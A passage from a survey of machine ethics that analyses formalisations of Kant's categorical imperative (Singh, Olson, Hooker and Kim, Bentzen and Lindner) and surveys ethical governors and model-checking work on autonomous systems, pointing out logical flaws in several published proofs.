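The logical reading has trouble with acts that don't depend on a convention. Singh's *Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022) gives the example of a mother who kills her crying children so that she can sleep. Killing would still be possible if every mother did this. On the practical reading, which Korsgaard defends, the maxim fails because the mother's own mother might have killed her as a baby, so she could not count on being alive to sleep. Olson and Singh both adopt this reading. It requires both logic and knowledge of how people would react if everyone acted on the maxim.

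### Kroy's symmetry and Powers's doubts

In 1976 Moshe Kroy published a partial formalisation of the first two versions of the categorical imperative, Kant's name for the basic moral law. According to Singh, Kroy's version of the universal law formula requires that an act permissible for one person be permissible for everyone:

P A(a) → ∀x P A(x)

Olson considers this closer to the Golden Rule than to Kant. It is weak, because a code that permits everyone to commit murder satisfies it, and so does one that forbids everyone to breathe.

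Thirty years later, Powers (2006), in *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, considered three ways a machine might apply Kant's test. It could check a maxim for consistency, use commonsense reasoning with rules that allow exceptions, or check whether the maxim coheres with the machine's other commitments, as in logics of belief revision. The main problem with the first option, which Powers had already described in *Deontological Machine Ethics*, is that a consistency test alone may forbid only obviously contradictory maxims.

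Kant's own examples rely on extra principles. *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative* (McDonald, 2022) summarises Powers's discussion of suicide. Kant rules out suicide from self-love by adding that the purpose of self-love is to further life. But this principle has exceptions, since even Kant might allow someone to die to save the people they love. To handle such principles, a program would need a non-monotonic logic, in which a new fact can cancel a conclusion. Powers also pointed out that if the test works only as a constraint, it shows what is forbidden but not what is obligatory.

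### Would the reasons survive if everyone acted on them?

Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, wrote a version of the test in quantified modal logic in 2018. They start from an "action plan", C(a) ⇒ A(a), which means that agent a takes the conditions C as sufficient reason for the act A. □S means that it would be irrational for the agent to deny S, so ◇S means that the agent can rationally believe S. P(S) means that S is physically possible, so P no longer stands for permission. A plan passes only if

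◇P(C(a) ∧ A(a) ∧ ∀x (C(x) ⇒ A(x)))

In words, the agent can rationally believe that it is possible to act on these reasons while everyone else with the same reasons does the same.

Suppose a customer steals a watch because they want a new one and can get away with it. Many other customers want one too, and if they all stole whenever they could get away with it, the shop would lock up the watches and install alarms. The thief could then no longer get away with it. The thief cannot rationally believe otherwise, so the plan fails the universal law test.

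The formula expresses the question precisely, but answering it requires knowing how shops behave. Hooker and Kim accept this. For now, they expect human programmers to work out the plans and apply the test. As a next step, they suggest an artificial "ethical blocks world" in which a computer could do this. In a 2021 article with Thomas Donaldson, they proposed that neural networks supply the facts. McDonald doubts that this would be enough, because the machine would also have to imagine a world in which everyone acts differently and judge what it is rational to believe about that world.

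The test also forbids some harmless plans. Suppose someone visits a museum at nine on Mondays because they like quiet galleries and the museum is quiet then. If everyone who likes quiet galleries did this, the museum would be crowded, so the plan fails the test for the same reason that stealing the watch does. This is a general problem for the practical reading, since many ordinary plans work only because other people have different ones.

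McDonald also objects that the test permits too much. A society in which nobody helps anyone is possible, as Kant conceded, so a plan to ignore people in need passes. Hooker and Kim check only whether the agent can conceive of the universal law, not whether the agent can will it. They do add two principles, one against interfering with other people's plans and one requiring the agent to maximise utility among the remaining plans. McDonald would prefer to give more weight to Kant's second formula, the formula of humanity, which forbids treating a person merely as a means.

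### Using people and benefiting them

Bentzen and Lindner (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, had already turned the formula of humanity into a working program. They extended the causal agency models of their HERA library, which describe acts and their effects, with a list of the people involved and a record of which acts and effects are good or bad for whom. Their main definitions are:

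- An act treats someone as an end if at least one of its goals is good for that person and none is bad for them.
- An act uses someone as a means (reading 1) if the act, or something it causes, affects that person and helps to bring about a goal.
- An act uses someone as a means (reading 2) if any direct consequence of the act affects that person.

An act is permissible if everyone it uses as a means is also treated as an end. In the trolley problem, diverting the trolley onto the one person is permissible on reading 1, because that person's death does not help to save the five, but forbidden on reading 2. Bentzen and Lindner leave the choice of reading to whoever builds the model.

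The program's verdicts sometimes differ from those of other principles. If Bob has his leg amputated to survive, double effect forbids it as a bad means to a good end, but Bentzen and Lindner's principle permits it because the goal benefits Bob. If Bob gives Alice flowers only because her delight will please Celia, the act is forbidden, even though everyone ends up happier. It becomes permissible if Bob also wants Alice to be happy. Bentzen and Lindner welcome this result and accept that a taxi passenger must have the driver's income among their goals. This seems stricter than Kant, who objected to treating people *merely* as means. A driver who has agreed to the fare is arguably not treated merely as a means, but the model doesn't represent agreement.

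The program's verdict depends heavily on how the modeller describes the case. In the model of a false promise, Bob's act is "borrow", his goal is to keep Alice's hundred dollars forever, and the modeller has marked both as bad for Alice. The model doesn't represent a promise or a deception, so picking Alice's pocket would have the same model with a different label. In the model of suicide, Bob is in great pain and his goal is to be dead. Bentzen and Lindner argue that death can't benefit him because it destroys him. If the modeller had written his goal as relief from pain and marked it as good for him, the program would have permitted the suicide.

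Two of Kant's examples caused difficulty. If Alice is drowning and Bob walks on, he isn't using her, so both rescuing her and walking on are permissible. Bentzen and Lindner therefore added a principle that one should choose the permissible act whose goals benefit the most people. They could not handle Kant's duty to develop one's talents, because being lazy and becoming a great artist both benefit Bob.

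### An axiom in Isabelle

Singh returned to the universal law formula and added it to an existing Isabelle embedding of Carmo and Jones's dyadic deontic logic, in about 100 lines of code. A maxim M is a triple (C, A, G) of circumstances, act and goal. The main definitions, for an agent s, are:

Willing: will(M, s) := ∀w (C → A(s))

Effective: effective(M, s) := ∀w (will(M, s) ↔ G)

Not universalisable: ∀w ((∀p will(M, p)) → ¬effective(M, s))

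An agent wills a maxim if they perform its act whenever its circumstances hold. A maxim is effective if its goal comes about exactly when the agent wills the maxim. It is not universalisable if it is ineffective when everyone wills it. Under the axiom, any well-formed maxim that is not universalisable is prohibited.

Willing in this sense does not depend on the agent's goal. If two nurses always give morphine in the same circumstances, one to relieve pain and the other to hasten death, each counts as willing both maxims. The definition also treats a maxim as a statement that is true or false. In *Formalizing Kant's Rules*, Evans (2020) rejects that view of Kant's rules in general and represents them as conditional commands and permissions in a logic related to input/output logic.

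The axiom was restricted to well-formed maxims after Singh found in an experiment that it is inconsistent if it covers maxims whose circumstances already contain the act or the goal, such as "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast". A similar maxim, "When everyone eats breakfast, I will eat breakfast in order to live forever", shows how a contradiction can arise. Everyone wills this maxim automatically, since each person eats breakfast whenever everyone does. Nobody lives forever, so the maxim is never effective, and the axiom prohibits it. If a prohibition is an obligation not to act in the circumstances, then I ought not to eat breakfast given that everyone, including me, is eating it. Carmo and Jones's logic rules out this obligation because it allows an obligation only if someone could fulfil it in the circumstances.

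Singh considers this a philosophical discovery, since the literature had not discussed well-formedness and a maxim like the one about breakfast can't guide anyone's actions. The system then gave verdicts on cases that philosophers have argued about:

| Case | Assumptions about the case | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | The goal requires someone to believe a falsehood. If everyone utters a particular falsehood, nobody believes it. | prohibited |
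| Joking | The goal does not require anyone to believe the falsehood. The assumption about trust is the same. | permissible |
| Lying to a murderer at the door | The murderer won't search the house if he believes the victim is out. People disbelieve what they take to be a lie. If everyone wills a maxim, people expect anyone they believe to be in its circumstances to act on it. | permissible |

The last verdict follows an argument by Korsgaard. A murderer normally hides his intentions when he asks where his victim is, so he assumes you don't know he is a murderer. He will believe your lie even in a world where everyone lies to murderers. If he announces what he plans to do, the argument fails, and Korsgaard thinks you should refuse to answer.

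### Every well-formed maxim is prohibited

The printed definition of well-formedness is much stronger than Singh's explanation of it:

well-formed(M, s) := ∀w (¬(C → G) ∧ ¬(C → A(s)))

In ordinary logic, "if C, then G" is false only when C is true and G is false. So the definition requires that at every possible world the circumstances hold, the goal fails and the agent doesn't act. Such an agent never wills the maxim, so it is never true that everyone wills it. The condition for being "not universalisable" starts with "if everyone wills it", so it is trivially true. The axiom therefore prohibits every well-formed maxim, regardless of its content.

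Singh's printed proof about lying fits this diagnosis. It cites the assumptions that the maxim is well formed and that its circumstances hold, but not the definition of lying or the assumption about trust, so the same steps would also prove that watering the plants is prohibited.

Joking should then be prohibited too, because Singh assumes that the maxim of joking is well formed. If Isabelle can also prove that joking is permissible, the assumptions about joking must contradict each other or the axiom, and anything follows from them. The same is true of the example of the murderer at the door. According to a comment in that proof, the commonsense assumptions are unused, and the proof cites only the assumptions that the murderer's maxim is well formed and that he is at the door.

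Singh had checked the axiom with Nitpick, which found a model, so the axiom is consistent. The contradiction appears only with the added assumptions about a particular case, and running Nitpick on those as well would probably have exposed it. The natural repair is to move the negations outside "for all worlds", so that a maxim is well formed if its circumstances don't guarantee the goal or the act. Singh's proofs would need to be redone, since they rely on the stronger definition.

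Singh also wrote eight tests of whether a formalisation is faithful to Kant. The new system passed all eight, Kroy's formalisation passed two, and the deontic logic without any added axiom passed none. Kroy's version passed the test that obligations are the same for everyone but failed the test that obligations never contradict each other. Singh used the tests to guide development, so the perfect score is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it appears. Three of the tests check whether the system can prohibit acts that are impossible to universalise, acts that depend on conventions and acts that don't. A system that prohibits every well-formed maxim would pass these three, and none of the eight checks whether some harmless maxim is permissible.

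### A logic of willing

Olson's Formula of the Universal Law Logic, published in April 2026, also uses the practical reading, but derives the contradiction from rules about willing and causing. It has quantifiers over agents, actions and objects. Does(a, b) means that agent a does b, and Causes(φ, ψ) that doing or omitting something causes ψ. Wills(a, φ) means that a wills φ, and For(φ, ψ) is the maxim of doing φ for the purpose ψ. "Permissible", "impermissible" and "obligatory" apply only to maxims, so the logic can judge the same act differently when it has a different purpose. The rules for the new operators are:

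| Rule | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Causes(φ, ψ) ⊢ φ → ψ | If the cause happens, so does the effect. |
| R2 | Wills(a, φ) ⊢ ¬Wills(a, ¬φ) | Nobody wills both a thing and its opposite. |
| R3 | φ → ψ ⊢ Wills(a, φ) → Wills(a, ψ) | Whoever wills something wills what follows from it. |
| R4 | Wills(a, φ) → Alive(a) | Willing has preconditions, such as being alive. |
| R5 | For(φ, ψ) ⊢ φ ∧ Wills(a, ψ) | Whoever acts for a purpose does the act and wills the purpose. |
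| R6 | For(φ, ψ) ⊢ Causes(φ, ψ) | The act causes the purpose. |

Olson explains R6 as meaning that a rational agent must *take* the act to be a cause of the purpose. But the formula requires the act to actually be a cause, so in this logic nobody acts for a purpose and fails to achieve it.

To universalise a maxim, one replaces its names with variables. The agent and anyone or anything named in the purpose get "for all", and names that occur only in the act get "there is". Olson's main example is Karli, who makes a false promise to Jan in order to get money for travel. The universal law is

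∀x (Wills(x, HasMoney(x)) → ∃y Does(x, falsePromise(y)))

which means that everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to someone. A maxim is permissible if no contradiction follows from the background facts together with the assumptions that the agent wills the universal law and wills the maxim.

Olson uses three background facts in this case:

- B1: Someone other than Karli wills to have travel money.
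- B2: A promise gets someone the money only if the other person believes it.
- B3: People believe promises only if nobody makes false ones.

The proof, slightly condensed, is:

1. Karli wills the universal law (first assumption of the test).
2. Karli wills that someone makes a false promise (from 1 and B1, by R3).
3. Karli wills that nobody believes promises (from 2 and B3, by R3).
4. Karli wills that her false promise does not cause her to have the money (from 3 and B2, by R3).
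5. Karli does not will that her false promise causes her to have the money (from 4, by R2).
6. Karli wills her maxim (second assumption of the test).
7. Karli wills that her false promise causes her to have the money (from 6, by R6 and R3).
8. ⊥ (from 5 and 7).

So the maxim is impermissible. But B3 is so strong that the proof doesn't need the universal law. By R5, Karli's maxim already implies that she makes a false promise. By B3, that one false promise is enough to stop everyone from believing promises, and by B2 the promise then cannot get her the money, which contradicts R6. The test is meant to identify people who make an exception of themselves, but here Karli's maxim fails whatever anyone else does. An honest borrower's maxim would also fail in any world where somebody has once made a false promise. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional abuse, and plans to add quantifiers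 such as "most" and "few".

The universal law does play a part in the other two proofs. In the second, Karli murders a rival candidate to get a job and keep it securely. Olson assumes that murder secures the job only if nobody murders the murderer, and that someone else wants the job over Karli. Under the universal law, that person murders Karli, so murdering her rival would not secure the job. In the third, Karli never helps anyone, to have time for leisure. Everyone wants leisure, so under the universal law nobody helps her. Olson assumes that nobody can live without help, so Karli wills that she is not alive. By R4 she must also will that she is alive, because otherwise she could not will anything.

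Olson concludes from the third proof that Karli ought to help someone. But an obligation keeps the purpose of the maxim it comes from, so the formula literally means that she ought to help someone *in order to have leisure*, which is a strange motive for a Kantian duty.

Olson gives all three proofs by hand and does not report running any of them through a theorem prover. A program that searched for further consequences of the rules might have found a problem with R3.

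### Willing what is not yet true

Ordinary modal logics have a rule like R3, but it applies only when φ → ψ is a theorem. In the proofs, Olson also applies it to conditionals that are true because of background facts, such as B3. This has a consequence that Olson does not discuss. Suppose Karli is a surgeon who operates on Jan to cure her. M stands for the maxim and G for "Jan is cured", which is false before the operation.

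1. ¬G.
2. Karli wills M (assumption of the test).
3. M → G (by R5, M implies that she operates, and by R6 and R1, operating leads to G).
4. Karli wills G (from 2 and 3, by R3).
5. G → ¬G (from 1, since a conditional with a false "if" part is true).
6. Karli wills ¬G (from 4 and 5, by R3).
7. Karli does not will ¬G (from 4, by R2).
8. ⊥ (from 6 and 7).

The operation is therefore impermissible. The argument uses no facts specific to surgery, so every maxim is impermissible if its purpose is not yet true and the background facts include this. Lines 4 to 8 need only R2 and R3, which together imply that nobody can will anything they know to be false. The maxim of *not* operating in order to cure Jan is impermissible for the same reason. Olson defines an act as obligatory for a purpose if omitting it for that purpose is impermissible, so the operation is also obligatory.

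The logic has no times, and adding them would not be enough to solve this problem. It could reconcile a purpose with the present facts, since "Jan will be well tomorrow" doesn't conflict with her being ill today. But the test also requires Karli to will the universal law, which is normally false as well. For example, not everyone who wants travel money makes false promises. Once the background facts include that, willing the universal law leads to a contradiction even without the maxim.

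Restricting R3 to theorems is the obvious remedy, but Olson's proofs would then stop working. In the first proof, line 2 depends on B1, line 3 on B3 and line 4 on B2, and none of these is a theorem. Repairing the proofs would require Karli to will the background facts along with the law and the maxim. The logic would also need a new rule for combining them, since it currently has no way to infer from "Karli wills φ" and "Karli wills ψ" that she wills both together.

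Someone would then have to decide which facts to carry over into the imagined world. They must include the fact that another person wants travel money, because otherwise the universal law might not lead anyone to lie. They must also leave out the fact that Karli has no money yet, because including it would bring back the contradiction. A rule that keeps general facts and drops particular ones would not work, because both of these facts are particular. The choice can determine the verdict, so it needs a justification beyond giving the right answer.

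Olson says, without proof, that the logic would permit surgery on a willing patient. This is not obvious, even with R3 restricted. Jan's name occurs in the purpose, so under Olson's rule for universalising, the law would be that everyone who wills that a person be cured operates on that person. In that world, people without medical training would operate on their sick relatives, and patients with large families would have many operations. Whether Karli's operation would still cure Jan depends on which of these facts one includes.

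### Who describes the act?

Olson's maxims deliberately leave out circumstances, because people could tailor the circumstances to make a maxim pass the test. Singh's example is "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money". Few people have that name, so even if all of them lied, others would still trust what they hear, and the maxim passes. Singh accepts this limitation and suggests that future work find ways to classify circumstances as morally relevant or irrelevant.

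Olson replaces names with variables, which blocks the trick with the name. But one can hide the same detail in the description of the act, for instance by treating "false promise made on a leap day" as a kind of act. In another example from Olson, Karli describes the murder of Jan as destroying a collection of cells. The description is true, and the maxim might pass because the background facts cover murder but not cells.

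The way a maxim describes the circumstance can also make a harmless act fail the test. Suppose a man plans to marry another man so that they can share their lives, and his maxim gives the circumstance as "when I am a man". Some critics of Kant object that this maxim fails because sexual reproduction would end if every man acted on it. Singh reports that Kantians reply that the real maxim begins "when I love a man", and not every man does. The reply is convincing, but it depends on knowing why people marry, and the formula does not include that knowledge.

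Hooker and Kim offer the most precise solution, which requires an action plan to be as general as possible while still describing the agent's real reasons. Suppose an ambulance driver is late for an appointment with the boss and uses the siren to get through heavy traffic. A narrow plan to use the siren when late for an appointment with the boss passes the test, because this happens too rarely for the city to act. But the driver would also use the siren when late to collect the children from day care. The real plan is therefore to use it whenever being on time is important, and this plan fails the test because the city would crack down if every driver followed it.

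This rule handles the case of John Doe, who would presumably still lie for money under another name. But it fails when an agent's reasons really are that narrow. A driver who would misuse the siren only for appointments with the boss passes the test, although the misuse is just as wrong. The rule also requires evidence about what the agent would do in other situations. That evidence may be easier to get for a machine whose programmers have written down its conditions for acting. However, Hooker and Kim treat the programmer as the agent, so the test applies to the programmer's reasons, which may be broader than the rule written into the machine.

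Others think no formal rule will be enough. Sanwoolu, who defends using Kant's test to guide AI systems, appeals to human practical judgment to answer the objection that the test cannot tell us how to form maxims. Olson likewise concedes that finding the right description probably still takes moral intuition, and cites proposals by O'Neill and Barbara Herman as possible ways forward. If Sanwoolu and Olson are right, a programmer who uses Kant's test can avoid listing the forbidden acts but must still decide whether to encode Karli's act as a murder or as the destruction of some cells.

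## From a checked theory to a checked machine, 2016 to 2026

A proof that an ethical theory forbids an act does not stop a machine from doing it. Robert, the robot ordered not to harm its prisoner, proved that it ought not to destroy the prisoner and then did so anyway. Benzmüller and colleagues apply theories to particular systems in LogiKEy's third layer, but the prover still works on a description of the system, and that description may be wrong. To make a machine's acts conform to the theory, some researchers have a separate reasoner approve each act before the machine carries it out. Others add a check to an existing system, or verify the program that makes the machine's decisions.

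### Approving each act before it happens

A separate ethical reasoner sits between the part of the machine that proposes acts and the part that carries them out. It takes one or more proposed acts and a description of the situation, usually as formulas, and returns a veto, a permission or a ranking.

*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) credits Ronald Arkin and colleagues with the first implementation, an "ethical governor" for autonomous weapons. It intercepted any command to use lethal force and compared the evidence with prohibitions and obligations from the laws of war. If the command violated a prohibition or left an obligation unfulfilled, the governor vetoed it. Otherwise it looked for the weapon, targeting pattern and release position most likely to hit the target with little collateral damage. Arkin and colleagues assumed the weapon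 could identify its targets accurately and supplied the identifications with each test scenario.

Other groups made similar assumptions. Most of the systems that Dennis and Fisher surveyed either turned sensor data into formulas in very simple ways or received the formulas ready-made. Dennis and Fisher propose a design, which they had not implemented, where a single ethical arbiter gets its facts from several specialised modules, since a simulation can predict collisions but is little use for judging risks to someone's autonomy.

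The method that Bringsjord and colleagues developed from 2006 onwards has four steps:

1. People choose an ethical theory and a code that falls under it.
2. They write the code in a suitable logic, such as DCEC.
3. They give it to a prover, such as ShadowProver.
4. They build the resulting reasoner into the robot's operating system, so that it controls what the other modules can do.

The last step is meant to prevent cases like Robert's. With this design, the robot acts only on a proof, provided that every command passes through the reasoner and the formulas describe the act and the situation correctly. The ethical proof doesn't guarantee either condition, so engineers would have to verify the operating system separately and test the sensors.

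A reasoner that can only veto actions also can't make the robot help anyone. Alan Winfield and colleagues in Bristol therefore built a "consequence engine", which simulates what the robot and the people around it might do next. It can divert a robot from its task to intercept someone walking towards danger. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, wrote a version whose decisions they could verify, but left its use on physical robots to future work.

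### Checking a system that already exists

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also wanted to apply double effect to systems that other people had built, including neural networks. They require such a system to be a "gray box", meaning that one can establish at any time what it intends and what it is forbidden to do. The check also needs a utility function and a way to tell which effects are means to other effects.

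A system that only maps percepts to actions fails this requirement, because the same action can be permissible with one intention and forbidden with another. Asking the system what it intends would make the check depend on a truthful answer. Utilities cannot replace intentions, because an agent may value a result highly without intending it. Most people would like to win a million dollars, for example, but do not intend to, because they know it is out of reach.

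Govindarajulu and Bringsjord sketch how two kinds of system could meet the requirement. One is a STRIPS-style planner, a classical planning program with an explicit goal and a list of actions. Each action has preconditions and specifies which facts it adds and deletes. The goal provides the intention, and an ethical ranking of the actions provides the prohibitions. An effect e₁ is a means to e₂ if e₁ is a precondition of some action in the plan and a later action adds e₂.

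Taken literally, this definition excludes some effects that are means and includes some that are not. Suppose a hospital robot plans to end a patient's life support and then transplant the organs into five other people. The patient's death is a precondition of the transplant, but it does not count as a means because the transplant itself saves the five and no later action does. Or suppose a robot spills some water, mops it up and then delivers a painkiller. The wet floor counts as a means to relieving pain because it is a precondition of mopping and the delivery comes later. It would not count if the robot mopped after the delivery.

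The other sketch is for a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model of an agent that maximises reward without seeing the whole state of the world. Such a model normally treats each state as a single unit, so one can't separate its good effects from its bad ones. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest splitting states into variables with separate utilities, and adding goal states that the agent tries to reach, which would serve as its intentions. However, an agent trained only to maximise reward might ignore a goal its designers had specified. Both sketches are preliminary, and neither includes an experiment.

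Most neural networks in 2026 do not meet the gray box requirement. Their developers can inspect every number in a network, but the numbers are not labelled as intentions or prohibitions. A language model can describe its aims, but Govindarajulu and Bringsjord were reluctant to rely on this kind of self-report. Its instructions specify a goal, but the check is partly meant to establish whether the model is pursuing that goal. Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, consider it unrealistic to verify arbitrary internals of large language models with current techniques.

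One way around this is to leave the final decision to a symbolic program, as *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) recommends. A neural network could then recognise objects or suggest plans, while a program with explicit rules chose among the plans. Engineers could verify how the program chooses, but not whether the network recognised objects correctly. Another way is to verify a simplified model of the network, though the result applies to the network only as far as the model matches it. In *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024) give one algorithm that checks whether a trained agent has the right obligations and another that changes its behaviour to meet them. They illustrate both on abstractions of neural decision policies and on toy gridworlds.

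### Exploring every state of the program

If the agent's decisions come from an ordinary program, a model checker can verify them by exploring every state the program can reach and testing whether a given property holds in all of them. If there are finitely many states, the search always finishes, given enough time and memory.

In 2016 Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher, Marija Slavkovik and Matt Webster published an article on verifying the ethical choices of an unmanned civilian aircraft. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) repeats its main definitions. An ethical principle Eφ means that the agent considers it unethical to make φ false or let it become false. A policy is a finite set of principles, ranked by how bad it is to violate them, with ties allowed.

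The same four researchers, including Dennis and Fisher, had published a prototype in 2013 in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*. They assume that the aircraft's normal plans are ethical, so the policy matters only when no plan is available or a plan has failed. The agent then asks a planner for new plans, each labelled with the principles it might violate. It prefers the plan whose worst violation is least serious. If plans tie on this, it prefers the one with the fewest violations at that level. If they are still tied, it compares their less serious violations in the same way.

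They devised three emergencies with the help of a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot. The numbers are the ranks of the principles each plan might violate, and higher numbers are worse:

| Emergency | Available plans | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| The brakes fail on the runway | turn left into the runway lights (1, 2); turn right towards a member of staff (1, 3); go straight on towards a manned aircraft (4) | turn left |
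| Another aircraft approaches head on, and turning right has not helped | turn left, against the rules of the air (2); return to base (4); make an emergency landing (2, 3, 4) | turn left, then return to base if that fails |
| Fuel is low and there is no safe landing site | land on an empty road (2, 4); land in a field with power lines (1, 2, 3, 4); land in a field with people (2, 5) | land on the road |

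In 2013 they model-checked only the case of the approaching aircraft, which could appear or disappear at any point. If φ₁ to φ₄ are its four principles, from least to most serious, one of the verified properties is

□(B concern(φ₃) → B others_violate(φ₃, φ₄))

Here □ means "always" and B means "the agent believes". In words, whenever the agent's chosen plan violates φ₃, every plan it has not yet tried violates φ₃ or φ₄. Each principle has one such property. Each property took 21 to 25 seconds to verify, and the checker explored 54 states.

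These four properties do not fully determine the agent's choice. Suppose turning left has failed, and a faulty program makes an emergency landing instead of returning to base. The landing violates three principles, including the most serious one, but all four properties would still hold because returning to base violates the most serious one too. Dennis and colleagues add that further properties of this kind can establish that the agent always chooses the most ethical plan. Dennis and Fisher describe the 2016 result as showing that the agent violates a principle only if all other available options are worse.

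The brake failure shows why checking every scenario would be useful. The printed program for that case reverses the ranks, giving damage to the agent's own aircraft rank 4 and hitting a manned aircraft rank 1. Under the rule for comparing plans, the agent would continue straight into the manned aircraft. Dennis and colleagues report that it turned left, so the program they ran was presumably correct. A model checker would have found the mistake, because properties like the one above specify the order of seriousness separately from the program.

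The guarantee covers the agent's choice among labelled plans, in every sequence of events the model allows. It does not cover the sensors, the flight controls or the labels themselves. The labels came from planners written by hand for each scenario. The method also ignores how badly a plan violates a principle. A plan that might injure one person counts the same as one that might kill fifty, if both violate only "do not collide with people".

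### The house that would not evacuate

A program can follow its ethical theory and still do something its makers think is wrong. Dennis and Fisher therefore distinguish two kinds of property to verify, one of which is that the program follows the theory. For example, researchers programmed a robot to follow Isaac Asimov's laws and checked every way of ranking two or three available tasks under them. Whenever the robot chose a task that violated the third law, which requires it to protect itself, every alternative violated one of the first two.

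The other kind of property is that the program does the right thing in situations where people agree on the answer. Dennis and Fisher tried to verify that a smart home would always evacuate its residents in a fire, but it failed to do so at night. People could leave only if the lights were on, and the model gave "lights on" a utility of −1 because lighting uses electricity. The program followed the doctrine of double effect, so it could not use this bad effect as a means to get people out. The model also listed "lights on" as the intended effect of switching on the lights, which breaks the doctrine's rule against intending bad effects.

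Dennis and Fisher use this example to argue that such checks are needed even if the people affected have approved the values and their order of priority, which some researchers think is enough. Almost anyone would approve a small penalty for wasting electricity and a large reward for safety without noticing what follows from them. The house's developers could not agree on how to correct the problem. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating electricity use as a separate effect of the lights being on, so that it no longer counts as a means to the evacuation.

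Ghosh and Smith, in *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions* (2025), connect model checking with deontic logic. They classify an autonomous system's actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden, then check temporal properties of the resulting model. They built a prototype and ran experiments on it.

### Deontic temporal logic and recorded decisions

One can check a system's past decisions if it has no program that anyone can usefully check. *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics* (Priya and Rao, 2025) combines SDL with operators for time. At time t, Oφ means that φ is true at t in every world that is ideal at t, and □φ means that φ is true from t onwards in the same world. The order of the operators matters because ideals can change. O□φ means that by today's norms φ ought to stay true, while □Oφ means that at each later time the norms then in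 force will require φ.

Priya and Rao's general axioms have some odd consequences. One axiom is that a system is ethical if an external algorithm explains its decisions. Another is that an ethical system is always fair. It follows that a lender can make a biased system permanently fair by attaching an explanation tool to it.

They then tested two systems using Z3, an automatic solver, and example datasets. One was COMPAS, which estimates how likely defendants are to reoffend, and the other approved loans. Each had to satisfy five properties:

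| | Properties satisfied | Properties not satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | assessing people with prior offences is permissible; people labelled as likely reoffenders may eventually appeal | assess people without using sensitive attributes; do not label people because of sensitive attributes; do not label people who have no prior offences |
| Loans | every applicant gets a decision; applicants with a good enough credit score or income get a loan; rejected applicants may eventually appeal | similar applicants get the same decision; do not base decisions on sensitive attributes |

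Priya and Rao conclude that neither system is ethical. Several of their formulas, however, do not express these properties. The rule against labelling people because of sensitive attributes is

¬P(η → σ)

where σ means that a person's risk score is at least 5 out of 10. η is supposed to mean that the system considers the person's sensitive attributes, but the dataset doesn't record this. Priya and Rao therefore count η as true of every African-American defendant and false of everyone else. In SDL, ¬P(η → σ) is equivalent to O¬(η → σ). As in Singh's definition of a well-formed maxim, the negated conditional is stronger than it looks, and the formula means

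O(η ∧ ¬σ)

In words, every defendant ought to be African-American and have a low score. Any dataset that includes a white defendant violates this rule, whether or not the scores are biased. For the same reason, the rule about prior offences means that every defendant ought to have no prior offences and a low score. The corresponding rule for loans means that every applicant ought to be a woman and be refused.

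The rule about assessing people without using sensitive attributes, O(¬η → λ), has a different fault. The variable λ should mean that the system assessed the person, but Priya and Rao take its value from a column that records whether the person reoffended. The formula therefore means that everyone who is not African-American ought to have reoffended.

The printed algorithm also gives Z3 no rules for O and P, so Z3 can satisfy that last formula by making everything obligatory. The failure that Priya and Rao report probably comes from a version without O, which they print separately. Their example of a violation, a person with a risk score of 1 and a recorded outcome of 1, does not involve race.

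COMPAS may well be biased, but these results are not evidence of it. Some of the successes are equally uninformative. "Every applicant gets a decision" became O(δ ∨ ¬δ), where δ means that the applicant gets a loan. Every system satisfies this formula because the obligation contains a tautology. The requirement that similar applicants get the same decision is a better test, because it fails only if two applicants with similar incomes and credit scores get different decisions. But the formula does not mention gender, so both applicants could be men, and a failure would not by itself show gender bias.

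Priya and Rao limit their method to the decisions recorded in a dataset. It does not cover the system's internal weights or its training, and they make no claim about the systems in use. A system that passed could still treat the next applicant unfairly, even if the formulas were correct.

### Verification throughout development

All these checks apply to a finished system. Drechsler and Plump propose using ethical verification while a system is still learning. In 1950 Alan Turing suggested building a "child machine" and educating it instead of programming an adult mind. In early 2026 Aydin and colleagues applied this idea to language models and called it "model raising", meaning that training conveys values from the start. Drechsler and Plump add formal properties that a program can check, and call the result Formal Raising.

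Each property has a priority and may also be "hard". To compare two acts, the program finds the highest priority at which they violate different numbers of properties, and prefers the act that violates fewer at that priority. This is nearly the rule that the aircraft used for its plans. In one example, an attacker asks where someone is. Telling the truth would endanger a life, a violation with priority 100, and lying would violate truthfulness, which has priority 50. The program prefers the lie, although no rule permits lying to save lives. If two acts violate the same properties, the program reports that it cannot decide.

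Developers would use these verdicts to create training examples and preferences, or to reward the model for satisfying the properties. Cases the program could not decide would go to a human teacher. The program could also remove bad options before a finished system acts, but the program would then be another separate reasoner.

Drechsler and Plump wrote the comparison program in C and tried it on a few invented cases, but they did not train a model with it. In their table of properties, non-discrimination is hard but protection of life is not, and an act that violates a hard property always loses to one that doesn't. If a robot could save a patient only by discriminating, the program would let the patient die. Their example of a hard property weighs discrimination against a minor inconvenience, so it does not raise this conflict.

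The program is guaranteed to rank acts according to the table if it is given correct information about which properties each act violates. A model trained on the program's verdicts has no such guarantee. As Drechsler and Plump point out, training can strongly discourage a kind of behaviour and still leave some chance of it.

### Use outside the laboratory

None of these works reports an ethical reasoner or verifier in regular use outside the laboratory. Arkin's governor ran on prepared scenarios, and Winfield's engine ran on small robots in experiments. Dennis and colleagues hoped their proofs would help get unmanned aircraft certified, but did not report that a regulator had used them. COMPAS is a real tool, but Priya and Rao checked a dataset rather than the tool in operation.

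Dyoub and Lisi (2025), in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, find that most implementations of machine ethics have been evaluated only informally or not at all. Their own method represents ethical decisions as rules with degrees of truth and checks the rules for gaps, contradictions, circularity and redundancy. They illustrate it with a single medical case.

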